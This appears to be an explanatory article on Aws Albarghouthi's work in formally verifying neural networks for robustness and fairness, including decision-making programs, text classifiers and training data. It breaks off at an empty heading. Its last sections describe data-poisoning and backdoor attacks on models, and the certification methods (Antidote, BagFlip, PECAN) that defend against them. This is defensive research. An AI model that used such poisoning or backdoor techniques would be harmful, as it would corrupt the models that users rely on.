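# Aws Albarghouthi on formal verification of neural networks for robustness and fairness

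## Who is Aws Albarghouthi, and how can a neural network be verified?

Aws Albarghouthi is a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who works on formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a program has a given property for every input in a given set. Testing checks only some of those inputs. Albarghouthi first worked on ordinary software and later applied the same methods to programs produced by machine learning.

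He earned a doctorate at the University of Toronto with a thesis on ordinary software, *Software Verification with Program-Graph Interpolation and Abstraction* (2015). Its algorithms went into UFO, a verifier for C programs. UFO won four gold medals, each for first place in a category, at the 2013 International Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP, *Results of the Competition*, 2013).

Albarghouthi came to Wisconsin in 2015, according to Levin's *Aws Albarghouthi wins Class of 1955 Teaching Excellence Award* (2022). From 2017 he also published on fairness and machine learning, starting with FairSquare, a tool for proving decision-making programs fair. His curriculum vitae lists three posts at Amazon Web Services: visiting academic in 2022, principal applied scientist in 2023–24 while on leave from the university, and Amazon Scholar since 2025. The biography for his 2026 keynote,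 *The Rise & Collapse of a Quantum State*, still lists him as an associate professor at Wisconsin and says he has spent the past few years building and analysing software for future quantum computers, including compilers. He has also continued his work on privacy, with a 2025 paper on differential privacy, a limit on how much one person's record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs.

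### Networks as programs

Albarghouthi wrote the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) for senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students, including those new to both deep learning and verification. The reason for the book is that neural networks are fragile but people still use them in cars and malware detectors, and researchers already have decades of methods for proving things about programs. Part 1 defines networks and the properties one might want them to have. Part 2 covers constraint-based verification, which turns the network and the property into one logical formula. Part 3 covers abstraction-based verification, which runs the network on a whole set of inputs at once, and ends with ways to train networks that are easier to verify.

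In 1949, Alan Turing gave an early proof about ordinary code. He showed that a short routine computes factorials by proving a lemma for each instruction and then joining the lemmas together. Nobody can do the same for a network that recognises cats, because nobody can write down the mathematical function it ought to compute. If somebody could, there would be little reason to learn it from examples. Albarghouthi therefore proves narrower properties that he can write down and, like Turing, works piece by piece.

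A neural network is a graph whose nodes each take numbers from earlier nodes, perform one simple operation and pass the result on. Some nodes compute an affine function, which multiplies the inputs by constants and adds a constant. Others apply an activation function, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, x), which returns 0 for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. The book's first example applies a ReLU to the affine function 2x + 1, so the network computes max(0, 2x + 1). An image classifier is built the same way, with many more nodes and one output score per label.

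The graph has no cycles. Even a recurrent network, whose usual diagram contains a loop, unrolls into a graph without one for an input of known length. This makes networks easier to verify than ordinary programs in one respect. Albarghouthi observed in the thesis that most questions about ordinary code are connected to the halting problem and therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them in every case. A network built from affine functions and ReLUs always halts after a known number of steps. If the property can be stated with linear inequalities, an algorithm can always determine whether the network satisfies it, though this may take a very long time.

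### Writing the property down

A specification is the exact statement of the property to be proved. The textbook writes it as a precondition, which is what one assumes about the inputs, then one or more calls to the network, then a postcondition, which is what must be true of the outputs. Take a grayscale image c of a handwritten digit, stored as 784 numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier f:

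```
{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 }
r1 ← f(x)
r2 ← f(c)
{ class(r1) = class(r2) }
```

In words, the classifier must give the same label to c and to every image x whose pixels are each within 0.1 of the matching pixel in c. This is an example of robustness, which means that a prediction stays the same under a specified set of changes. Albarghouthi introduces the example as a change in brightness, but the precondition lets each pixel change independently, so it also covers faint random speckle. It doesn't cover adding a small bright dot to a dark background, because that changes a few pixels by much more than 0.1. A proof holds only for this particular c, so any other image needs its own proof.

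An x that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition is a counterexample. One is enough to refute the property.

The collision-avoidance example has a different form, because no reference input appears in it. A network on board an autonomous aircraft receives the speeds of the aircraft and of an intruder, their angles to each other, the distance between them and the previous action. It gives a score to each possible action (steer left or right, steer strongly left or right, do nothing), and the aircraft takes the action with the lowest score. The network replaces a very large table of rules. Katz and colleagues verified several properties of this system in 2017, including this one:

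```
{ d ≥ 55947, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 }
r ← f(d, v_own, v_int, ...)
{ score of "nothing" in r is below 1500 }
```

If the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow, while the aircraft itself is fast, doing nothing must get a low score. A network could satisfy this postcondition and still turn the aircraft, because doing nothing doesn't have to get the lowest score.

### Proving it with constraints

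A network as small as max(0, 2x + 1) can illustrate both families of methods. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the claim to verify is that the output r is at most 3.

The constraint-based method looks for a counterexample in a way that cannot overlook one. It writes down everything that would have to be true of a counterexample, using v for the value between the two nodes:

- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 (the precondition)
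- v = 2x + 1 (the affine node)
- if v > 0 then r = v, and if v ≤ 0 then r = 0 (the ReLU)
- r > 3 (the postcondition, negated)

An SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, then checks the formula. This example can also be checked by hand. If v > 0, then r = 2x + 1, and r > 3 forces x > 1, which contradicts the precondition. If v ≤ 0, then r = 0, which is not greater than 3. No x satisfies all four lines, so no counterexample exists and the property is true. If the claim had been that r is at most 2.5, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as x = 0.9, where r = 2.8.

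The same method works for larger networks, with one small formula per node and equations that connect each node's inputs to the outputs of earlier nodes. The formula grows only in proportion to the network, but solving it takes a lot of computation. A typical solver first treats every inequality as a true-or-false variable and finds a combination of values that satisfies the logic. It then checks whether the inequalities in that combination can all hold at once arithmetically. If they can't, the solver rules the combination out and tries another, until it finds one that works or has none left.

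The difficulty comes from the "if" in each ReLU. One ReLU gave two cases above, and fifty can give up to 2^50, more than a thousand trillion. Katz and colleagues designed an algorithm called Reluplex that delays splitting the problem into these cases. It first solves the linear part of the problem without the ReLUs. If that part has no solution, the proof is finished. Otherwise, Reluplex picks a ReLU whose output does not match its input, repairs it by changing one of the two values, and solves the linear part again, since the repair may have broken something else. It splits a ReLU into its two cases only after repairing it more than a fixed number of times. The worst case remains exponential, but Reluplex handled larger networks than the plain method did.

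### Proving it with intervals

Abstract interpretation runs a program on a simple description of a set of inputs instead of on one input. In its simplest form, interval analysis, the description is a lower and an upper bound for each value.

The same network takes inputs in [0, 1]. Doubling gives [0, 2], and adding 1 gives [1, 3]. The ReLU, max(0, x), never decreases as x grows, so we need to apply it only to the two endpoints, which leaves [1, 3] unchanged. This proves that every possible output is at most 3, without a search or case analysis.

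Each operation needs its own rule for intervals. To add two intervals, add their lower bounds and add their upper bounds. To multiply an interval by a negative constant, multiply both bounds and swap them. If each rule covers every output its operation can produce, chaining the rules covers every output of the network. The proof is piecewise, like Turing's, with one lemma per node.

For a classifier, the final check compares the labels' scores. If the analysis puts the score of label 1 in [0.1, 0.2] and the score of label 2 in [0.3, 0.4], then label 2 has the higher score for every input in the set, which proves robustness. If the second interval were [0.15, 0.4], the two would overlap and the analysis would be inconclusive. The network might still be robust, because the overlap could come from scores that never occur together or that the network cannot produce at all.

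The two methods also work well together. In the small example, interval analysis shows that the ReLU's input lies in [1, 3], so the input is always positive and the ReLU leaves it unchanged. A constraint-based verifier can then drop the case v ≤ 0 before it starts. On a large network, each ReLU settled this way avoids a potential doubling of the work.

### Where intervals lose precision

A network can compute x − x using one node for −x and another that adds −x to x. The output is always 0, but interval analysis on [0, 1] computes [−1, 0] for −x, adds [0, 1], and gets [−1, 1]. Intervals give the range of each value but not how the values are related, so the sum allows x to be 1 in one place and 0 in the other.

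A zonotope keeps some of that information. It writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables that each range from −1 to 1. The input becomes 0.5 + 0.5e and its negation becomes −0.5 − 0.5e, which add up to exactly 0 because both contain the same e. In two dimensions, a zonotope is a shape whose sides come in parallel pairs, such as a parallelogram. A polyhedron is even more flexible, because any set of linear inequalities can bound it.

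A single ReLU shows how much the choice of shape matters. For inputs from −1 to 1, its graph is a line that bends at zero. Interval analysis encloses that line in a rectangle of area 2. The textbook's zonotope is a parallelogram of area 1, and its polyhedron is a triangle of area 0.5, the smallest convex shape that contains the line. A smaller area generally means fewer impossible outputs to carry into the next layer. However, the parallelogram includes outputs as low as −0.5, which a ReLU can't return and the larger rectangle excludes.

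Tighter shapes require more computation. An interval's bounds can be read off directly, and a zonotope's bounds take a short sum. Finding a polyhedron's bounds means solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem, and the list of inequalities grows with every ReLU whose input can fall on either side of zero. Zonotopes grow too, since each such ReLU adds a new shared variable. In practice, people discard some of these variables, which saves time but loses precision.

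### Exactness against scale

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it can prove every true property of the kind it handles. Interval analysis is sound but incomplete. So are analyses that use zonotopes or polyhedra, although they fail to prove true properties less often. The constraint-based method is sound and complete for networks made of affine functions and ReLUs, and it also produces a counterexample when a property is false.

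That completeness depends on the activation function. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, is not made of straight pieces, so linear inequalities can only enclose it. For example, the encoding might allow any output between 0.5 and 0.73 for inputs between 0 and 1. Proofs remain valid under such an encoding, but the solver may find a counterexample that the actual network cannot produce.

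Soundness is also conditional, because these proofs usually treat the network's values as real numbers, while computers round them. Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust once rounding is taken into account. Solvers can reason about the individual bits instead, but this is usually slower.

A sound verifier can give up completeness and still be useful, because whatever it proves is true, and giving up completeness lets it handle larger networks. Verifying a ReLU network exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Albarghouthi wrote in 2021 that exact methods had reached networks with about a hundred thousand ReLUs, which he called a triumph given the hardness of the problem, but small next to the leading networks of the time. Abstraction-based methods, with the help of graphics processors,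 had reached networks with up to a million neurons in more than thirty layers. Nearly all of that work concerned small numerical changes to the pixels of an image. He considered it unclear whether the work would carry over to rotated images or to malware detection.

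## Can a decision-making program be proved fair?

Employers, banks and courts use programs to help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and how to sentence people. In the blog post *Fairification*, Albarghouthi (2017) cited an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica that had found bias against African Americans in risk-assessment software used by courts, including some in Wisconsin. Albarghouthi asked whether a verifier could prove such a program fair, much as it can prove that an ordinary program never divides by zero.

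He had set out the idea a year earlier with two Wisconsin colleagues, Loris D'Antoni and Samuel Drews, and Aditya Nori of Microsoft Research. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) described a verifier that takes a decision-making program, a population model and a postcondition that defines fairness. It returns a proof that the program is fair or a proof that it is unfair.

The population model is a small probabilistic program that generates random people of the kind the decision-making program will be used on, and it serves as a precondition. Earlier definitions measured a program's fairness against a particular dataset, which might not represent those people. The four researchers imagined a government agency publishing a population model, perhaps built from census data. Any organisation whose algorithm made consequential decisions would then have to measure the algorithm's fairness against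 that model.

For hiring, the specification looks like this:

```
{ v ~ population model }
r ← program(v)
{ P(r = hire | minority) / P(r = hire | not minority) > 1 − ε }
```

Group fairness requires that the minority's hiring rate, divided by everyone else's, be above a threshold slightly below 1. US employment guidelines inspired the definition, and under their "80% rule" the threshold is 0.8. Variants of the definition compare only qualified applicants, or add a second condition that prevents the minority's rate from being much higher than everyone else's.

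Individual fairness requires that similar people get the same decision. Formally, if v and v′ are two similar applicants, the probability that the program treats them differently must be below ε. This is close to robustness, and it is harder to prove than group fairness because it compares two runs of the program. A program that hired the same share of each group by lottery would satisfy group fairness but badly fail individual fairness, because it would often treat near-identical applicants differently.

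### A program that never sees ethnicity

The paper's example is a short decision tree that uses only an applicant's college rank and years of experience. It hires anyone from a top-5 college and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5, so a graduate of the 20th-ranked college needs more than 15 years of experience.

In the population model, college rank follows a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and experience has mean 10 and standard deviation 5. The model also represents ethnicity as a number, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and people with a value above 10 (about 16% of the population) form the minority. The model adds 5 to the college rank of every minority applicant, so they tend to come from lower-ranked colleges.

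The paper doesn't print the hiring rates, so they are calculated here from those distributions. For the majority, experience minus rank has mean 10 − 25 = −15 and standard deviation √(5² + 10²) ≈ 11.2. The cut-off of −5 is 0.89 standard deviations above the mean, and the program hires 18.6% of the majority, including the very few people who get in only through the top-5 rule. For the minority, the mean is −20, the cut-off is 1.34 standard deviations above it, and the program hires 9.0%. The ratio of the minority rate to the majority rate is about 0.48, so the program is unfair by any threshold mentioned so far, although it has no access to ethnicity.

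In a follow-up the next year, the same team changed the rule to count experience five times over. The same calculation gives these rates:

| Rule | Majority hired | Minority hired | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience − rank > −5 | 0.186 | 0.090 | 0.48 |
| 5 × experience − rank > −5 | 0.868 | 0.824 | 0.95 |

The new rule passes a threshold of 0.9. It also hires about 86% of all applicants, whereas the old one hired 17%. An employer with few jobs to fill could not use it, but the postcondition allows it.

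### How FairSquare finds a proof

Group fairness depends on rates, so one rejected applicant cannot refute it the way one counterexample refutes robustness. The verifier has to measure the probability of a whole set of applicants. *FairSquare* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented the first tool that does this automatically for fairness.

In the hiring example, three random numbers describe each applicant, so an applicant is a point in three-dimensional space. The majority applicants whom the program hires fill a region of that space. The probability of drawing one of them is the region's volume, weighted so that common combinations of numbers count more than rare ones. This volume is hard to calculate because one side of the region is slanted. A box's probability is easy to calculate because the model draws the three numbers independently, so it is the product of three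 one-dimensional probabilities.

FairSquare therefore uses an SMT solver to find a box that lies entirely inside the region, then another that doesn't overlap the first, and so on. Suppose the first box holds majority applicants from colleges ranked 10 or better with more than 5 years of experience. The program hires all of them, and their share of the population is 0.84 × 0.067 × 0.84 ≈ 0.047. A second box, with ranks from 10 to 15 and more than 10 years of experience, adds 0.84 × 0.092 × 0.5 ≈ 0.039. Together they give a lower bound of 0.086 on a probability whose true value is about 0.156. For an upper bound, FairSquare fills the space outside the region with boxes and subtracts their total from 1.

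The order of the boxes greatly affects speed, since a solver could spend its time on combinations that almost never occur. FairSquare approximates each bell curve with a few flat steps, which the solver can handle, and uses them to look for probable boxes first. It then stretches each box as far as possible.

Bounds on the probabilities give bounds on the fairness ratio. FairSquare proves the program fair once the lower bound passes the threshold, or unfair once the upper bound drops below it. No finite number of boxes can fill a region with a slanted side, so the bounds can keep getting closer to the true ratio without ever reaching it. If the true ratio and the threshold are both exactly 0.9, the threshold always stays between the bounds and the tool never reaches a result. Given enough time, it decides every other case correctly.

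The boxes also serve as a certificate. As Albarghouthi and colleagues noted in the original proposal, an outside body could check that each box lies where it should and add up the probabilities itself.

### The same program, fair and unfair

To test FairSquare, the team trained eleven small programs on a well-known income dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The programs were four decision trees, four linear support vector machines (which compare a weighted sum of a few features with a cut-off) and three neural networks with one or two hidden nodes. The team also altered two of them to favour women. The postcondition required a program to predict high income for women at more than 0.85 times the rate for men.

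The team checked all thirteen programs against three population models inferred from the same dataset. One draws each feature independently. The second is a Bayesian network, in which features can depend on one another, and the third adds a constraint between two of the network's features. With a limit of 900 seconds per problem, FairSquare solved 32 of the 39:

| Population model | Proved fair | Proved unfair | Undecided |
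|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 11 | 0 | 2 |
| Bayesian network | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Bayesian network with constraint | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Six programs were fair under the first population model and unfair under the second. If features are independent, college education and capital gains carry no information about a person's sex, so a program that never uses sex as an input is automatically fair. The Bayesian networks model the dependence between these features and sex, and several decision trees were unfair under them even though none uses sex as an input.

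This is a serious problem for the idea of an official population model, because whoever writes the model can determine whether a program is judged fair. It also weakens the case for replacing datasets with models. A model inferred from an unrepresentative dataset is unrepresentative too, though its assumptions are at least explicit, so others can inspect them.

The two altered programs passed under all three models. One gave women a 15% chance of having a low-salary decision reversed, and its accuracy on the training data fell from 79% to 76%. The other moved the cut-off for women and lost one percentage point of accuracy.

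FairSquare did much better than two earlier tools that also give exact guarantees. Those tools solved only three problems, all decision trees, under the plain Bayesian network and none under the constrained one. But the programs were tiny. The largest neural network that FairSquare reached a verdict on had two inputs and two hidden nodes. Researchers were already proving robustness for far larger networks at the time.

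### Trading certainty for scale

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, got past this limit by giving up absolute certainty. Their tool, VeriFair, draws random people from the population model, runs the program on each and counts the favourable decisions in each group. Statistical inequalities limit how far the observed rates are likely to be from the true rates. VeriFair keeps sampling until the chance of a wrong verdict is below a level the user chooses, which was one in ten billion in their tests.

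VeriFair finished each of FairSquare's 39 problems within 200 seconds. When Bastani and colleagues reran FairSquare on their own machine, it timed out on four, and the two tools agreed on the other 35. FairSquare was faster on several small problems, but VeriFair's advantage grows with size because it runs the program without analysing its internals. Bastani and colleagues also applied VeriFair to a network that recognises hand-drawn sketches, with a second network generating the sketches as the population model. The two networks had about 16 million parameters, compared with 37 in FairSquare's largest network, and VeriFair took 697 seconds.

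VeriFair's answers also fill the gaps in the earlier table. Of the eleven unaltered programs, the seven most accurate, at 79% to 82% on the training data, are unfair under both Bayesian networks, while the four least accurate, at 65% to 74%, are fair under both. A likely reason is that the features that best predict income in this dataset also differ between men and women.

VeriFair's one-in-ten-billion chance of error is small compared with the chance that the population model is wrong, a risk FairSquare shares. The more practical drawback is that VeriFair produces no certificate made of boxes that an outsider can check, so an auditor would have to run the sampling again. Like FairSquare, it may never finish if the true ratio is exactly at the threshold.

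### Repairing an unfair program

Once a verifier has shown that a program is unfair, its owner will want to fix it while keeping it useful. A program that hires everybody has a perfect ratio, but it doesn't help an employer choose between applicants. In *Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews therefore looked for the program closest to the original that passes the fairness check. They measured distance by the probability that the two programs make different decisions about a random applicant.

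One example is a rule that hires only from universities ranked 1 to 10, in a population where minority applicants tend to come from lower-ranked ones. The rule fails a fairness threshold of 0.8. Hiring only from ranks 10 to 15 passes, but it changes the decision for about half of all applicants and turns away nearly everyone the old rule hired. Hiring from ranks 5 to 17 changes about 40% of decisions. Extending the range to ranks 0 to 15 changes only about 20%, so it is the best of the three.

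The search method, called DIGITS, keeps the program's structure and changes only its numerical constants. It samples applicants and considers the ways of dividing them into hired and rejected. For each division, an SMT solver searches for constants that produce it. DIGITS then checks whether the resulting program is fair and how far it is from the original, and FairSquare verifies the final choice. The number of divisions doubles with each new applicant, so DIGITS records which partial divisions are impossible and skips any division that contains them. In one run with 50 applicants, it examined 53,255 of about a thousand trillion possible divisions.

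The team tested DIGITS on six small classifiers trained on income data, all of which had failed a threshold of 0.85. DIGITS repaired each one within 600 seconds, and the best repairs changed between 3% and 14% of decisions. Letting DIGITS change more constants allowed more possible repairs but often gave worse results, because the search became slower and covered fewer applicants in the time available. With enough samples, DIGITS will very probably get close to the best repair, provided that some programs near it also pass, but this may take more than ten minutes.

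### Checking fairness while the program runs

A proof made before deployment can become irrelevant if the real applicants differ from the population model. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Programming*, replaced the model with the program's actual decisions. Programmers already write assertions, such as "x must be positive here", that stop a program when they turn out false. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky built a Python library that lets a programmer write a fairness requirement above a function in the same spirit:

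```
@spec(pr(r|s) / pr(r|¬s) > 0.8)
```

Here r means that the decision is favourable and s means that the applicant belongs to the minority. Each time the function makes a decision, the library updates its counts and calculates upper and lower bounds on the ratio. If the whole range falls below 0.8, the library reports a violation at a confidence level the programmer has set.

They tried it on one of the FairSquare classifiers, with simulated applicants, a required ratio of 0.9 and a confidence level of 85%. The true ratio was about 0.7, and the library needed about 8,000 decisions to report the violation. When they altered the classifier to bring the ratio down to about 0.6, the library needed about 3,800. They also tested individual fairness, counting two people as similar if their education levels differed by at most two. Similar people got different results about 45% of the time, though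 the limit was 5%, and the library reported this violation after about 5,000 decisions.

By the time the bounds are conclusive, the program has already judged thousands of people unfairly. Albarghouthi and Vinitsky replied that a large company may receive thousands of applications a day, and that a developer watching the estimate could step in earlier. The method also assumes that applicants arrive independently from a population that stays the same. Lending can break that assumption, because giving or refusing loans changes who applies later. They suggested discarding old decisions as a partial remedy. The library cannot check some definitions of fairness, such as those that ask what the program would have decided had one feature been different, because it only records decisions and never runs the program on hypothetical people.

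Later researchers have worked on several of these weaknesses. Maneriker, Burley and Parthasarathy (2023) built AVOIR, a system that needs fewer observations to check such assertions. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) presented monitoring as a complement to reducing bias before deployment. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) dropped the assumption of a fixed population. They modelled decisions as a sequence of coin tosses whose bias may drift, and studied how to monitor and enforce fairness. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that monitors fairness and displays the results, for uses such as lending, hiring and criminal justice.

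### When equally good programs disagree

A group-fairness proof leaves open how a program treats a particular person. All three repairs of the university rule pass, yet only one hires a graduate of the third-ranked university. In machine learning, several models are often about equally accurate but give different answers about the same person, which researchers call multiplicity. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, earlier researchers estimated that multiplicity affected 44% of test cases for linear models and 69% for decision trees.

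Some philosophers and computer scientists consider this unfair, since an applicant may be rejected only because the company happened to pick one model over another. If every employer buys the same software, that applicant may be rejected everywhere. In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, presented at a 2025 conference, Meyer, Kim, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2024) asked whether ordinary people agree.

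The researchers first surveyed 199 people about the stakes and uncertainty of various decisions, and used the answers to choose eight tasks. In the main study, each participant learned what multiplicity is, read about a model for one task and rated its fairness. They then learned that a second, equally good model disagreed with the first in some cases, and rated the fairness again. Finally, they chose how to settle the disagreements: use the original model, train a more complex one, ask a human expert, choose at random, or default to the good or the bad outcome for the person concerned.

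Learning about multiplicity did not greatly change participants' overall ratings. They thought multiplicity made the outcomes less fair but did not make the model inappropriate to use, which is roughly the reverse of what the earlier literature suggests. They preferred to leave disputed cases to a human expert, though this varied with the stakes and with whether the decision was a reward or a punishment. Random choice, which some philosophers recommend as the fairest method, came last. Participants also strongly opposed using one model and ignoring the other, which is the standard practice in machine learning.

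## What can be proved when the input or the training data changes?

The robustness proofs described so far concern images whose pixels change by small amounts. Text changes in discrete steps, as when people misspell words, drop them or swap in synonyms. Albarghouthi and several colleagues have worked on proofs for edited text, for training data that an attacker may have corrupted, and for databases that gain or lose one person's record. Each proof starts from an exact description of the changes it covers.

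### Changed text

*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) presents a small language for stating which edits a text classifier should withstand. The user lists transformations and sets the maximum number of times each can be used. Each transformation has a pattern that matches pieces of text and a rule that gives their possible replacements. For example, one transformation matches any stop word (a common word such as "are" or "at") and deletes it. With one use allowed, "They are at school" can become "They at school" or "They are school". With two, it can also become "They school".

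A user can combine transformations, for example by allowing one replacement of "nice" with "enjoyable" or "pleasant" and one swap of adjacent vowels. "This house is nice" then has six variants, including the original, because "house" has two forms ("house" and "huose") and "nice" has three. The variants don't include "plaesant" because two edits may not change the same characters.

The number of variants grows quickly with the length of the text and the number of edits. For a text of 56 words, deleting up to four stop words and replacing up to two words with synonyms gives at most 68,002 variants, which a computer can check one by one. For a text of 300 characters, deleting up to four characters and replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard gives more than 20 billion variants.

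The number of variants is a problem for training as well as for checking. Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Adversarial training aims to reduce the loss on the worst variant of each example, but 20 billion variants are too many to search. An attack such as HotFlip instead uses the network's gradients to estimate which edits will do the most damage, but it may miss the worst variant and so underestimate the loss. Interval analysis encloses all the variants at once, but it may overestimate the loss because the enclosure also contains points that match no real text.

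Intervals work well for substitutions because a network represents each character or word as a list of numbers, and a substitution changes the numbers at only one position. Zhang and colleagues take each change that one substitution can make, multiply it by the number of edits allowed, and enclose the results in intervals. For example, suppose "a" can become "z", "b" can become "g", and the user allows two edits to the string "ab". Doubling each change gives two points, and the point halfway between them represents "zg". The intervals therefore cover the double edit, even though the method never lists it. A deletion is harder to enclose because it shifts everything after it and changes the length of the text.

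Their training method, A3T, therefore splits the user's list of edits in two. It searches for harmful deletions, insertions, duplications and swaps, then computes intervals around each harmful variant to cover the substitutions. It trains the network on the worst resulting loss.

They tested A3T on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles into four topics, and SST2, where it is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. After training, they tried every allowed variant of each test example and counted the example as correct only if the network got all of them right. To keep this feasible, they limited the character edits to one of each kind in a review, or to the first 30 or 35 characters of a news article. In the table, the first number in each cell is the accuracy on unedited text and the second is the percentage correct on every variant:

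| Allowed edits | Ordinary training | Random edits | HotFlip | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News: 2 character swaps, 2 keyboard slips | 87.5 / 60.1 | 87.5 / 68.2 | 86.6 / 84.9 | 86.9 / 86.8 |
| Reviews: 2 deleted stop words, 2 repeated words, 2 synonyms | 82.4 / 42.4 | 81.0 / 46.2 | 81.2 / 51.0 | 77.7 / 59.8 |
| Reviews: 1 inserted character, 1 keyboard slip | 77.0 / 24.4 | 74.5 / 33.8 | 76.1 / 33.4 | 71.6 / 55.2 |

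Across the nine combinations of edits tested, A3T's score on every variant averaged 21.4 points higher than ordinary training's and 7.8 points higher than HotFlip's. (The paper gives 20.3 and 6.7 because its results list one gain of 25.7 points as 15.7.) A3T lowered accuracy on unedited reviews by up to 6.8 points, but accuracy on the news articles hardly changed.

The bottom row also shows why a failed attack is weak evidence of robustness. The network trained with HotFlip withstood the HotFlip attack on 70.4% of reviews, but it classified every variant correctly for only 33.4% of reviews.

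Trying every variant is a proof for that text and those edits, but it becomes impossible as the number of edits grows. In 2021 the same three researchers published ARC, which certifies long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) without listing the variants. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers called its state. Variants that begin the same way share the same early states. ARC groups the states by how much of the text the network has read and which edits it has encountered, then bounds the numbers in each group with intervals. For a fixed set of edits, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text.

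Zhang's doctoral dissertation, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (2024), reports results for an LSTM on film reviews with up to two stop words deleted and two words replaced by synonyms. After ordinary training, the network classified every variant correctly for 68.9% of the reviews, but ARC could certify only 4.6%. Training with ARC's intervals raised these figures to 77.0% and 72.5%, while accuracy on unedited reviews fell from 84.6% to 82.5%. The dissertation also includes preliminary work on a one-layer transformer, which it treats as two recurrent networks running in parallel, but the transformers in large language models have dozens of layers.

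### Changed training data

An attacker may also corrupt the examples a model learns from. This attack, called data poisoning, is easiest when the examples come from crowdsourcing or public websites. *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation* (Drews, 2020) describes the property to be proved as a specification whose precondition limits the attacker's power and whose postcondition is that the model is unaffected.

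Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, proved something narrower, about the prediction for one test input x. Suppose an attacker may have added up to n examples to the training set T, and nobody knows which ones:

```
{ T′ is T with at most n examples removed }
r1 ← learn(T)(x)
r2 ← learn(T′)(x)
{ r1 = r2 }
```

The clean training set is one of the possible sets T′, so if they all lead to the same label for x, the attacker's examples didn't change that prediction. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who alters or deletes genuine examples, and each new input needs its own proof.

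The obvious method is to retrain the model on every possible T′. With 13 examples and at most two removed, that means 1 + 13 + 78 = 92 models. But there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to remove exactly 10 examples from 1,000. Training all of those models at a million per second would take more than eight billion years.

Drews and colleagues chose decision trees partly because learning one is usually deterministic and depends on simple counts. Their small example has 13 training numbers, each labelled white or black. The learner splits them by the test that best separates the labels, which here is whether the number is at most 10. Seven of the nine numbers that pass the test are white and two are black, while the four that fail are all black. The tree therefore labels a new number, 5, as white.

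Their tool, Antidote, represents all the possible training sets by the full set T and the number n. After applying the question to get the nine examples, it records those nine and that up to two of them may be missing. At worst, both missing examples are white, which leaves five white out of seven. At best, both are black, and all seven that remain are white. The share of white examples is therefore between 5/7 and 1, so white is always the majority.

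Removing examples can also change which question the learner picks. Antidote calculates an interval for each question's score and keeps every question that might be the best. It follows only the branches that x would take, so it never builds whole trees.

Keeping several questions creates several groups of training sets. Merging the groups saves time but can lose a lot of precision. In one of the paper's examples, two groups that could each be missing one example merge into a group that could be missing five. Antidote can also keep the groups separate, which proves more but takes more time and memory. On black-and-white images of handwritten ones and sevens, with trees of depth three and up to 64 poisoned examples, Antidote proved 15 of 100 test images robust when it merged the groups, in 0.7 seconds on average, and 52 when it kept them separate, in 32 seconds.

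The team also used grayscale images of the same digits, with 13,007 images for training. Trees of depth two were 97.6% accurate. Antidote proved 38 of 100 test predictions robust to 64 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set, at around 800 seconds each. Each proof covered more than 10^174 training sets. Antidote is sound but incomplete, so some of the other 62 predictions may be robust. At depth three, the version that keeps the groups apart reached the one-hour limit on every grayscale image, even with 0.05% of the data poisoned.

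Training data can be wrong even if nobody has tampered with it. In 2021 Anna Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended the approach to data bias, again for decision trees. Users can specify, for example, that some records of a minority group are missing, that some labels are wrong, or both. The method tries to prove that training on any dataset consistent with this description would lead to the same prediction for a particular person.

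In 2023 the same three researchers used the term "dataset multiplicity" for the wider issue that several versions of a dataset may be equally plausible but may lead to different predictions. They showed how to calculate the effect exactly for linear models whose training labels may contain errors. In real datasets, under assumptions they considered reasonable, many predictions depended on which version the model was trained on.

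Neural networks are much harder to analyse in this way, because each training step depends on all the previous ones. BagFlip, which Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni published in 2022, therefore treats the training algorithm as a black box. It trains many models on small random samples of the data, with random changes added to the examples, and takes a vote among the models. A few poisoned examples reach only some of the samples, which limits how much they can change the vote. As Zhang explains in *Integrity of Deep Learning Model Training*, BagFlip's proofs are probabilistic, while those of a later method, PECAN, are deterministic.

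PECAN defends against backdoor attacks, in which poisoned examples teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger that the attacker later adds to an input. It trains networks on separate parts of the data and has them vote, so a poisoned example can affect only one network. It then uses robustness proofs to find which of the other networks would keep their answer despite a trigger. If enough of them would, the attacker cannot change the result. Both methods certify the vote of a specially built ensemble, whereas Antidote analyses an existing learning algorithm. In 2024 Philip Sosnin and colleagues analysed ordinary gradient-based training by bounding all the parameters a network could reach if some of its data were corrupted.

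### Changed personal records

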